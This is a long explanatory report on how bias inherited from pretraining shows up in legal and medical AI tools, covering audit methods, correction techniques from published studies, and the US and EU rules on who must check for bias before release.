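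Differences between countries are harder to measure, because their statutes don't correspond. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) started from people's problems instead. They rewrote 100 Reddit posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic so that they could have come from anywhere, then told three models that each problem arose in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Lawyers checked the law in each answer. The error rate differed significantly between the cities. All three cities use English, so the differences may be larger where people write about the law in other languages.

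Unlike those tests, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) did not give the models the user's location. It tested seven models on 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts relied on US law, and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts relied on Chinese law. Without that requirement, replies in English were more often general or compared several countries.

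The tendency appeared in all seven models, three of them from Chinese developers. The prompts were much shorter than most real questions, which often contain clues about location. Still, a Canadian or a Nigerian who asks a brief question in English could get a fluent answer about the wrong country's law. Instructing the model to be direct makes this more likely.

### How much of this comes from pretraining

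Hofmann and colleagues provide the best evidence of inherited bias in legal uses of language models. GPT-2 and RoBERTa had no human feedback or legal training, and the prompts contained no sample verdicts, so the models' prejudice must have come from pretraining. The researchers attribute it to web text, including mocking imitations of African American English. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model without such text.

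Later training can add to the bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers, to teach a language model what people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often scored African American English lower than mainstream English and matched human preferences about 4% less accurately when judging it. But reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so they may have inherited some of this bias.

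Hu and colleagues found bias linked to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. The models probably didn't learn this bias from court records, but they could have learned it from web text or alignment training. Most of the other evidence, including the studies of names, complaints and assumed jurisdiction, shows only that a finished system is biased or poorly informed, not how it became so.

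The evidence is thinner in law than in medicine. Maslenkova and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on different corpora for opioid prescriptions, and Khan and colleagues compared fairness across several pretrained models and a baseline trained from scratch for X-rays. None of these legal studies did either. The work on verdicts used invented trials. The gains in accuracy from legal pretraining are better documented than its effect on fairness.

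### An audit plan for a legal tool

Suppose a law centre wants to use a model to advise tenants. It could take 200 past enquiries, remove identifying details, and have its lawyers write down the correct advice before they see any output. It would then run each enquiry in several versions:

| What changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The client's name, with several names per group | Give the same advice |
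| The client's dialect or writing style | Give the same advice |
| The jurisdiction | Apply the law of the new place, even if the advice changes |
| The jurisdiction is missing | Ask where the client lives or state what it assumes |
| An important fact, such as the date of an eviction notice | Change the advice |

The check in the last row detects a model that looks fair because it gives everyone the same answer. Priest included a similar check, and all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

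Names and dialect need separate tests. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. Someone who speaks the dialect should write or check the dialect versions, since rewriting can alter the facts. When Priest had two other models check a sample of the rewritten complaints, one flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

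The centre should test one client at a time if the tool will work that way. If the tool will rank clients, for example to decide who gets a lawyer, the centre should test rankings and repeat them with the clients in reverse order. It also needs to measure the noise floor. With 200 enquiries and 20 changed answers, it could probably detect only net differences of about 6 percentage points or more. Detecting a half-point difference at the same rate of change would take about 31,000 enquiries, so a small organisation can only rule out large biases.

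Lawyers qualified in each jurisdiction should score the answers without knowing which version of the client each answer is for. Two of them should score a shared sample, because even experts disagree. In the study by Curran and colleagues, agreement between the two lawyers was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A model can cite a real law that doesn't answer the question. When Curran and colleagues asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial, one model cited a real section of an Act, but the section was about parole. When the lawyers check a citation, they therefore have to read the provision and confirm that it is in force, that no later decision has overruled it, and that it governs the client's case. *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning across jurisdictions, lists typical errors such as swapping one country's rule for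 another's, and the centre could use the same categories to sort its findings.

Some audit questions should contain a false premise, because clients often misunderstand the law. Dahl and colleagues asked language models what year certain Supreme Court cases had been overruled. None had been, but most of the models often gave a year.

Asking a model the same question several times can help lawyers decide which answers to check first. Curran and colleagues found that models were much less likely to be wrong when they kept giving the same answer. But a model can repeat an error every time, and Dahl and colleagues found that models were generally overconfident about legal questions, so lawyers should also check a sample of the consistent answers.

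## Correcting inherited bias

A hospital or law firm that has traced a bias to its base model can replace the model, correct it before adaptation, or change the adaptation data or method. It can also edit the adapted model, change the prompt, or limit what staff use the model for. Changing the adaptation data is the best-supported of these remedies.

### Choosing another base model

Replacing the base model helps only if the old model's bias would have survived adaptation and the new model lacks it. Wang and Russakovsky tested how often a bias survives. They pretrained one network to tell women from men in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, so that its features would depend heavily on gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every weight of each network on 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images and five runs for each, and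 compared false positive rates for women and men.

On seven of the attributes, the gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased control. On the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags) it was more biased, so a different base model would have helped. The inherited bias was worse when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the adaptation data or was harder to see than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because the analysis had only 22 observations.

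More adaptation data reduced the inherited bias. The gender network and the control became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. These numbers are approximate, since earrings were still among the four affected attributes at 1,024 images. Training from random weights was fairer, but it was too inaccurate to be a general solution when images were scarce.

Medical models aren't necessarily less biased than general ones. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) asked two general and two medical models whether patients needed a scan, changing only the patients' race and gender. The probability of "yes" varied by more than 15 points on six of ten questions for OpenBioLLM, a medical model, and on two for each general model. On one question, OpenBioLLM's probability varied by 35 points. Meditron, the other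 medical model, varied by less than 2 points on this task but was the most sensitive of the four to race and gender on pain treatment. A hospital therefore has to audit each candidate model on the decision the model will be used for.

Switching models means repeating both the adaptation and the audit. If the gap stays about the same, both models may share the bias, and a third model may be no better.

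### Correcting the model before adaptation

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a correction for bias against group names in hate-speech classifiers would survive later fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset, with a penalty for relying on group names:

**loss = classification error + α × sum of (importance of each group name)²**

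The researchers measured a word's importance by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without the penalty. The datasets came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias score in the table adds up how far the false positive rate for each group name differs from the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

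| First dataset → second | No first stage | First stage, no correction | First stage, with correction | Correction only on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction carried over best between the two halves of Gab, where it accounted for 7.7 of the 11.5 points of improvement. Between Stormfront and Gab, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech. The correction itself lowered the score by only 1.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

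Correcting the model directly on the second dataset reduced bias more than correcting it beforehand, but made the model less accurate. On the full Gab dataset, direct correction lowered the F1 score from 49.6 to 43.4, while the model that Jin and colleagues had corrected beforehand scored 49.9. Direct correction failed for tweets in African American English, where the model correctly classified about 77% of harmless tweets as harmless, compared with 78.8% without correction and 80% to 81% with correction beforehand.

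Other attempts failed or had mixed results. One model was first corrected for gender bias while predicting occupations. When it was then fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to, its gender gap was 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for a model that skipped the first stage. Correcting several biases at once worked for some combinations of datasets but not others. Freezing the corrected weights to preserve the correction made the model less accurate in all three tests and more biased in two.

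Steed and colleagues removed gender associations from RoBERTa but found almost the same pattern of bias after fine-tuning. Their results may differ from those of Jin and colleagues because the two teams corrected different things. Steed and colleagues changed how the model represented gendered words, and the biographies they used for fine-tuning could teach it the association again. Jin and colleagues changed how much the model relied on group names when making a decision, then mostly fine-tuned it to make a very similar decision. They also found that small changes to the corrected model's weights had less effect on the importance of those names, which would slow the return of the bias. The failure on pronouns fits this explanation because that task was quite different from predicting occupations. However, the teams also measured bias differently, and neither tested both corrections on the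 same task.

In *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024) reduced both kinds of bias without harming performance on biomedical tasks. But they measured bias in the pretrained models, and a lower score there doesn't guarantee fairer medical decisions.

Early correction is most attractive to an organisation that adapts one open-weight model for many similar tasks, because it only has to make the correction once. It still has to audit every adapted version.

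### Changing the adaptation data

Wang and Russakovsky then tested whether better adaptation data could offset a biased start. In one task, women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags in the test set. The researchers varied this share in the adaptation data, either by choosing different images or by giving some of the existing images more weight. These are the results for a network pretrained on photographs without labels, with 1,024 adaptation images:

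| Women's share of people with eye bags | AUC, different images | Extra false positives for men | AUC, reweighted images | Extra false positives for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about two-fifths with almost no loss of accuracy. Going to 40% nearly eliminated it but lowered the AUC by about 3 points. A similar change worked for recognising chairs as well as faces. In a chair test with 5,000 images, it reduced the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 without lowering the AUC. With only 128 images of faces, the researchers needed larger shifts.

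Reweighting is cheaper because it needs no new cases. The weight is the desired share divided by the present one:

**weight for women with eye bags = 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5**

**weight for men with eye bags = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875**

It also helps less, probably because it only repeats what the existing images of women already show. A model trained on an altered mix may wrongly estimate how common a condition is, so a hospital should reset its threshold using data that match its own patients.

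The experiment doesn't show how much of the original bias was inherited, because the unaltered adaptation data contained the same correlation. This matters less for correcting the bias than for diagnosing it, since altering the adaptation data can offset bias from both the pretrained model and the adaptation data.

More varied fine-tuning data can also help when the base model has seen too little of something. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognise household objects from around the world, using 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, while one pretrained on more diverse photographs scored 13.1%. Raising the diverse share to 20%, or about 13 more images from that collection, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than changing the base model gave.

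The remedy doesn't always work. In 12 tests on facial attributes, the researchers took a type missing from pretraining and raised its share from 10% to 30%. This made up for the gap in pretraining in six of the tests with 128 images and in eight with 1,024. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that inherited bias persisted in the experiments by Salman and colleagues because that team froze layers, but some of it also survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. That task was judging age, which may be harder to see than gender, and Wang and Russakovsky found inheritance worst when the attribute was harder to see.

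Balancing can also help one group and hurt another. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples based on difficult medical cases, balanced by gender and ethnicity. The accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the differences between ethnic groups grew. The table compares accuracy for each ethnic group with accuracy on cases that didn't mention ethnicity.

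| Patient described as | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Asian | −3.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Black | +2.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Hispanic | −1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| White | −3.5 points | +1.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.0 to 7.9 points. This could be due to chance, because the groups were probably small. The published differences are multiples of about half a point, which suggests only about 200 cases per group. If so, the 2.4-point deficit for Black patients is about five cases. Even so, a team that had checked only gender would have called the correction a success. Balancing also helped only partially in the chest X-ray study by Khan and colleagues.

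### Screening clinical notes before training

Clinical notes can add new bias during adaptation, for instance by describing some patients as "difficult" or "noncompliant". A word list alone can't find such language reliably, because "difficult patient" is a judgement but "difficult delivery" is not.

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge words in context. They used 55 keywords to find 1,015 passages in obstetric notes from a New York health system, and three clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, praising or neutral. GatorTron, a model with 345 million weights pretrained on clinical text, scored an F1 of 0.96 after fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B, about 200 times as large, scored 0.34 when prompted with the passage alone, 0.78 with the passage and keyword, and 0.84 with an optimised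 prompt and examples.

On notes from a Boston hospital, GatorTron's score fell to 0.66. Landi and colleagues report this as a 44% drop, but the drop calculated from the scores is 31%. In the reverse test, a model trained on the Boston notes, which came from many specialities, scored 0.80 on them and 0.71 on the obstetric notes. The researchers conclude that a detector must suit the speciality. This is sensible advice, but their sampling may explain part of the first drop. They sampled five passages per keyword from the Boston notes, while 13 of the 55 keywords never appeared in the obstetric notes.

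A hospital would need about a thousand labelled passages to copy this approach, plus a fresh sample from each department to check it. Deleting every flagged passage could remove many of one group's cases if doctors use such language more often about that group, so rewriting the passages may be safer. Landi and colleagues tested only detection, not how much screening would improve the final model. Screening also can't remove a bias the base model already has, as Steed and colleagues found when they deleted comments.

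### Changing the training method

A team that can't collect more cases from a small group can make the existing ones count for more. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, did this with reinforcement learning for models that diagnose from medical images. In the standard method, GRPO, the model gives several answers to each case, and training makes the better ones more likely. EQPO adds a weight for each patient group:

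**group weight = 1 / (√number of cases × average reward)**

The method rewards the model with 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and gives more weight to small groups and groups with poor results. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and the model does equally well on both, this weighting raises the smaller group's share of the training signal from 1/101, about 1%, to 1/(1 + √100), about 9%. When patients' details are missing, the method groups cases by how often the model gets them right.

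On seven image datasets, EQPO reduced the largest F1 gap between groups by 42.7% compared with GRPO in one model, from 9.2 points to about 5.3. The reduction is only about 24% compared with RLOO, another standard method, which had a gap of 7.0 points without any correction, but RLOO's overall F1 was lower than GRPO's (26.4 against 30.1). In MedGemma-4B, EQPO raised F1 by 12.5% over methods already designed to reduce bias, even without demographic labels, so improving fairness didn't require giving up accuracy.

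EQPO's extra weight can't help with cases that the model always gets wrong. GRPO compares the answers to a case with each other, so if they all earn a reward of 0, the learning signal is zero, and a larger weight doesn't change it. A group whose accuracy doesn't rise during training probably needs better examples rather than more weight.

Preference training works on the answers themselves. Poulain and colleagues took about 1,500 medical questions and had a stronger model, Gemini, answer each one without any demographic details. They added a randomly chosen race or gender to the question and had the model they wanted to correct answer it twice. The answer closer in meaning to Gemini's became the preferred one. They then trained the model on these pairs:

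**loss = −ln σ(β × (average log-probability of preferred answer − average log-probability of rejected answer) − γ)**

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, β sets the strength of the preference, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

The differences between patient groups shrank in all four models, and Meditron no longer showed significant bias on pain treatment. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher. The researchers found no major loss of accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical abstracts, but a test of that size could miss a loss of a few points, and it doesn't measure how well the models would perform in patient care.

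The method rewards similarity to a neutral answer, which isn't quite the same as fairness. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that both answers in a pair may be equally fair. The training could also teach a model to ignore sex or ancestry where they matter medically, so a hospital should include such cases in its test. The hospital should also check whether a gap has closed only because the model now gives everyone the same answer.

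### Editing a model's internal features

With access to the weights, researchers can also intervene while a model is running. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for where OLMo-7B represents a patient's gender. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers that one middle layer produced for the last word. They then asked the model to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, and replaced that layer's numbers for the disease name with the saved ones, doubled. The edit raised the share of men among the invented patients from 6% to 100%. The text stayed about as fluent as before, as measured by how well another language model could predict it.

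This shows that the researchers found the right place to edit, but the edit didn't correct the bias. About 24% of people with multiple sclerosis in the United States are men, so the edit replaced one error with a larger one. Race was harder to change. It was spread over early and middle layers, and edits worked better when they covered several neighbouring layers.

The edits are more useful for finding bias. Ahsan and colleagues removed gendered words from hospital notes about 1,000 women with anxiety, then set each patient's gender inside the model. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 points more often when the edit set them as female rather than male, and 8.3 points more often when it set them as Black rather than white. Both figures varied considerably between prompts. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the gender difference isn't necessarily an error.

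Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to remove a bias instead, in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. In two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and, in the smaller model, to incarceration. They switched this feature off while the models generated fictional patients. The table shows the share of those patients who were Black.

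| Condition | No correction | Prompt to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off was much less reliable on more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence of disease in hospital notes, and the researchers suggest it may be only marginally effective. One possible reason is that a real note activates many other features connected with race.

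Ahsan and Wallace also strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, yet none of the models' explanations mentioned race. These increases overstate the models' ordinary bias because the researchers chose the feature's strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a correction by a model's explanations.

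### Prompts and limits on use

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction and needs no access to the weights, but asking a model to be fair has had erratic effects. In tests by Benkirane and colleagues, one debiasing prompt also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, whether the patient was male, female or of unstated gender. A law firm may get better results by supplying relevant facts, as in the experiment on bicycle and car prices. Either way, it should test the new prompt on all of its cases and groups.

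If a gap remains, the organisation can limit what the model does. A hospital might let it summarise notes but not decide which patients are seen first, or have a doctor review every case from the affected group. Such reviews take staff time and may delay those patients' care, so the hospital should measure waiting times as well as errors. Deleting race from the input is not a reliable safeguard. Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer race from notes that no longer mention it.

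### Why a correction may fail at another hospital

A correction can work well on one hospital's patients and fail on another's. The largest test of this is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). The researchers started with ImageNet weights and trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They combined four diagnoses, four patient characteristics and six training methods with different settings and seeds.

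At the original hospital, models trained the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Two methods closed this gap with little change in AUC. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the worst results, and DANN, as used here, makes the features of different patient groups similar.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other sites. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally also had a higher one elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, the age gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, the gaps by sex and race had a correlation of −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, and positive but weak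 in another three.

A simple sum explains how this can happen:

**gap at new site = gap at old site + change for women − change for men**

One network trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. The original correction couldn't have prevented this gap, because the new images affected the two groups differently. Scanners, patients and labelling habits vary between hospitals, and any of these differences could affect one group more than another.

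At the original site, networks for detecting "no finding" that had smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so the same predicted probability could mean different things for different groups. They also had lower average precision and F1 scores. A team that checks only AUC and the gap in error rates would miss these drawbacks.

When the researchers had only Boston data to choose from, picking the networks whose features revealed least about patients' characteristics led, on average, to fairer results elsewhere than picking those with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston. DANN was the best of the training methods on this measure. The published p-values are implausibly small for 42 test settings, probably because repeated resamples were counted as new evidence. Other studies have found only a weak link between encoding race and unfairness. A hospital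 can use this rule to choose between similar models, but it still needs to measure error rates for each group on its own patients.

### Matching the remedy to the source

Each test in the table should cover every group in the original audit, using cases the team kept out of the correction.

| Diagnosed source of the bias | First remedy to try | Test that shows it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The base model has learned an association that the adaptation data don't contradict | Add varied cases in which the cue is unrelated to the answer | The gap shrinks across several seeds, including on cases that contain the cue |
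| The base model has seen too little of a group | Add cases from that group, then try another base model | The group's own error rate falls, not just its distance from other groups |
| The adaptation data contain a misleading correlation | Collect a better mix, or reweight the existing cases | The gap shrinks on an unchanged test set, with similar accuracy and calibration |
| Clinical notes contain stigmatising language | Screen them with a detector trained on notes from the same speciality | Clinicians confirm a sample of its decisions, and the retrained model passes a counterfactual test |
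| The developer's instruction tuning added the bias | Use another instruction-tuned version, or preference training if the weights are available | Answers change no more than the noise floor explains, except where medicine or law justifies a difference |
| The source is inside a vendor's closed model | Compare another vendor's model, then add relevant facts to the prompt | The net difference between groups falls on realistic cases, without a loss of accuracy |
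| The gap appears only at a new hospital | Add local cases and reset the threshold | Missed disease and false alarms are similar across groups on new local patients |

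## Who must check for inherited bias, and what to record before release

An inherited bias can reach a hospital or court without anyone choosing it, because the people who could find it work for different organisations. The developer of the base model doesn't know how others will use it. The company that adapts the model usually can't see the pretraining data, and the buyer often sees only the average accuracy.

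### One tool in four organisations

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads emergency department notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs care. It fine-tunes another developer's language model on 40,000 past cases from two hospitals. A supplier of electronic health records adds the tool to its software, and a third hospital switches it on. Few of the 40,000 cases mention an interpreter, so fine-tuning barely changes how the base model responds to that detail.

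The company tests the tool on 10,000 other cases. The tool gives too low a priority to 12% of the 400 patients who needed an interpreter and to 6% of the rest. The overall error rate is 6.2%, and it would be 6.0% if both groups had the lower rate, so a buyer who sees only the average has no reason to suspect a problem.

| Organisation | What it can't see | What it could have tested |
|---|---|---|
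| Base-model developer | That hospitals will use the model for triage | Common medical decisions, changing only the patient's background |
| Company that adapts the model | The pretraining data | Errors by patient group, and a second base model fine-tuned on the same cases |
| Records supplier | Usually both sets of training data | Whether the tool gives the same answers inside its software |
| Hospital | The training data and usually the weights | Errors on its own past patients, and counterfactual tests |

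The company was in the best position to find this bias. It knew the intended use, had the model's weights, and had a test set large enough to detect the 6-point gap, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points. If the hospital had only 40 past patients who needed an interpreter, its interval would extend about 10 points either side, so it could not distinguish a 6-point gap from no gap.

The same can happen in a court that buys a tool to summarise bail files. The court may know what share of the summaries lawyers judged accurate, but not whether the errors fall mostly on defendants who speak a particular dialect.

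### The US health non-discrimination rule

US law gives hospitals a duty to check for bias, although they know the least about the base model. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, as of July 2026) bars health organisations that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". These include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. According to DLA Piper (2024), the rule applies to any provider that receives Medicare payments.

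Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose input variables measure one of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The triage tool probably qualifies, because the notes give patients' age and sex. A need for an interpreter may also count as a measure of national origin, which the rule defines to include a group's linguistic characteristics.

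An X-ray model is a harder case because it has no input that measures race, yet networks can infer race from the image. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it has no duty to identify such a model as a risk, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The section doesn't mention base models or require any particular test, and it gives the hospital no right to information from the developer.

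Enforcement may also have become weaker. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule that changes how the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. Inherited bias usually fits that description because nobody intends it. Section 92.210's enforcement powers come partly from Title VI, so HHS may now find it harder to act against a hospital whose tool unintentionally serves Black patients worse. How far the change reaches is unclear, and claims about sex, age or disability rest on other laws.

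### Disclosure in health records

Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health records have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they provide. These include the tool's purpose, known risks, training data and performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026), as well as its validation across demographic groups (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

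This duty is about to end. The federal health IT office, ONC, published a rule known as HTI-5 in October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC proposed, but it drops the AI disclosures completely and ends the suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

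When ONC proposed the change in the Federal Register (2025), it cited developers' complaints about the cost of supporting tools that might use any item in a standard list of patient data, even phone numbers. It also noted that the original rule had relied on two executive orders, on racial equity and AI risks, that were no longer in force. In the final rule, as Nonalgorithmic reports, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule.

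Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some pointed out that the disclosures' real readers are the hospital's procurement and safety teams. This is a good objection, because those teams decide whether to release a tool long before a clinician sees it.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the disclosures covered only tools supplied as part of certified health records. A supplier also can't describe pretraining data that the base-model developer never showed it.

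### FDA review

Neither of the protections ONC pointed to fills the gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For AI tools that do count as devices, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommended reporting performance by demographic subgroup, but FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

The FDA is still working out its approach to generative models. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the models' "unique risks" and possible benefits for patients. A discussion paper creates no duties, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has checked a tool's base model for bias.

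Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools. None of these US rules applies to law firms or courts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the main duty to check for bias on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The high-risk uses in Annex III include emergency patient triage and tools that help judges research or apply the law. A law firm's own research tool generally isn't on the list.

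These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026.

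The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the 2024 text, a system loses it if its design changes significantly after the duties begin to apply. A new base model might well count as a significant change.

Article 10 is hard to apply to a base model because the triage company can examine only its own 40,000 cases and has never seen the web text the model was trained on. The 2024 text partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement in which suppliers give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. How much a large developer will reveal is uncertain.

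Another part of the Omnibus should make audits easier. Comparing error rates by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### Should developers disclose pretraining data?

Developers have several reasons to keep their pretraining data private. Competitors could copy how developers choose and filter sources, which is expensive to get right. Copyright owners could use a detailed list of sources in lawsuits. Web collections also contain personal information, and publishing the text would spread it further.

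Developers can also argue that auditors would learn less from disclosure than they expect. The work on The Pile by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues and the random-seed comparison by Yahia and colleagues support this argument, because in both the training text was a poor predictor of a model's bias.

Auditors need the pretraining data for other purposes, though. If it contains the test cases, the test results will look too good, and testing the model's outputs may not reveal the problem. Auditors can also use the data to find where a model is likely to lack knowledge, as with the medical abbreviations that Jia and colleagues studied. An auditor comparing two base models also needs to know whether they were trained on the same sources.

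On balance, auditors have a strong case for access to the training data but a weaker one for its full publication. A developer could name its main sources and their dates, then run searches on request. The triage company might ask how many documents about emergency care mention interpreters, or whether any of its test cases appear in the data. An independent auditor could run the same searches under a confidentiality agreement, so the company wouldn't have to trust the developer's answers. The EU's 2024 text requires less. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which may be enough to compare two models' sources but not to find a particular document.

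Searching the data cannot replace auditing the finished tool. A hospital that has to choose between a full list of sources and reliable error rates for each patient group should choose the error rates.

### The release record

Before release, the company and the hospital should write down what they know and don't know about the tool. After 28 December, no federal certification rule will require that US hospitals receive this information. Nonalgorithmic therefore advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again with every model update. A contract should also require the company to name the base model and give notice before it changes.

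The table shows a record for the triage tool after the company has tried to correct the gap. All the figures are invented. "Errors" are patients who received too low a priority.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Base model and version | Exact version and release date, numerical precision, prompt and temperature |
| Known pretraining sources | Public web text up to 2025 and licensed books. The developer would not give proportions |
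| Control: base model without fine-tuning | Errors for 22% of patients who needed an interpreter and 15% of others |
| Control: second base model, same cases | Errors for 11% and 9% |
| Results by group, final version | Errors for 8.5% and 6.0%, a gap of 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 5.3) |
| Noise floor | 4% of ratings change when the same prompt is run again |
| Counterfactual test | Adding a need for an interpreter to 1,000 cases made 45 ratings less urgent and 25 more urgent |
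| Corrections tried | Adding 600 varied cases with interpreters cut that group's errors from 12% to 8.5%. Asking for fairness in the prompt had no clear effect |
| Uses excluded | Setting priority for patients who need an interpreter, unless a nurse decides first. Any use for children, because the test set had too few |
| New audit required after | Any change to the base model, prompt or settings, use at a new hospital, or an alarm from routine checks |

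The record of both controls shows why the company kept its first base model. The second model had a smaller gap, 2 points compared with the first model's original 6, but mainly because it made more errors for everyone else. Patients who need an interpreter are better off with the corrected version of the first model.

The interval for the final gap includes zero, but this isn't evidence that the tool is fair, because the results are still compatible with a gap of 5 points. The counterfactual test also found a net shift of 2 points towards lower urgency. The record therefore excludes some uses.

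The record should mark unknown information as unknown, because a blank entry for pretraining sources could mean that the developer refused to answer or that nobody asked. For a small image model, the controls should include a version trained from random weights. A legal tool's record should also list the jurisdictions that lawyers checked and the date of the law they used.

### When the base model changes

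An audit applies only to the version tested. Even two copies of the same model can behave differently, as Young and Matthews found with Gemma, and a new base model could differ much more. A vendor may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the hospital may not notice.

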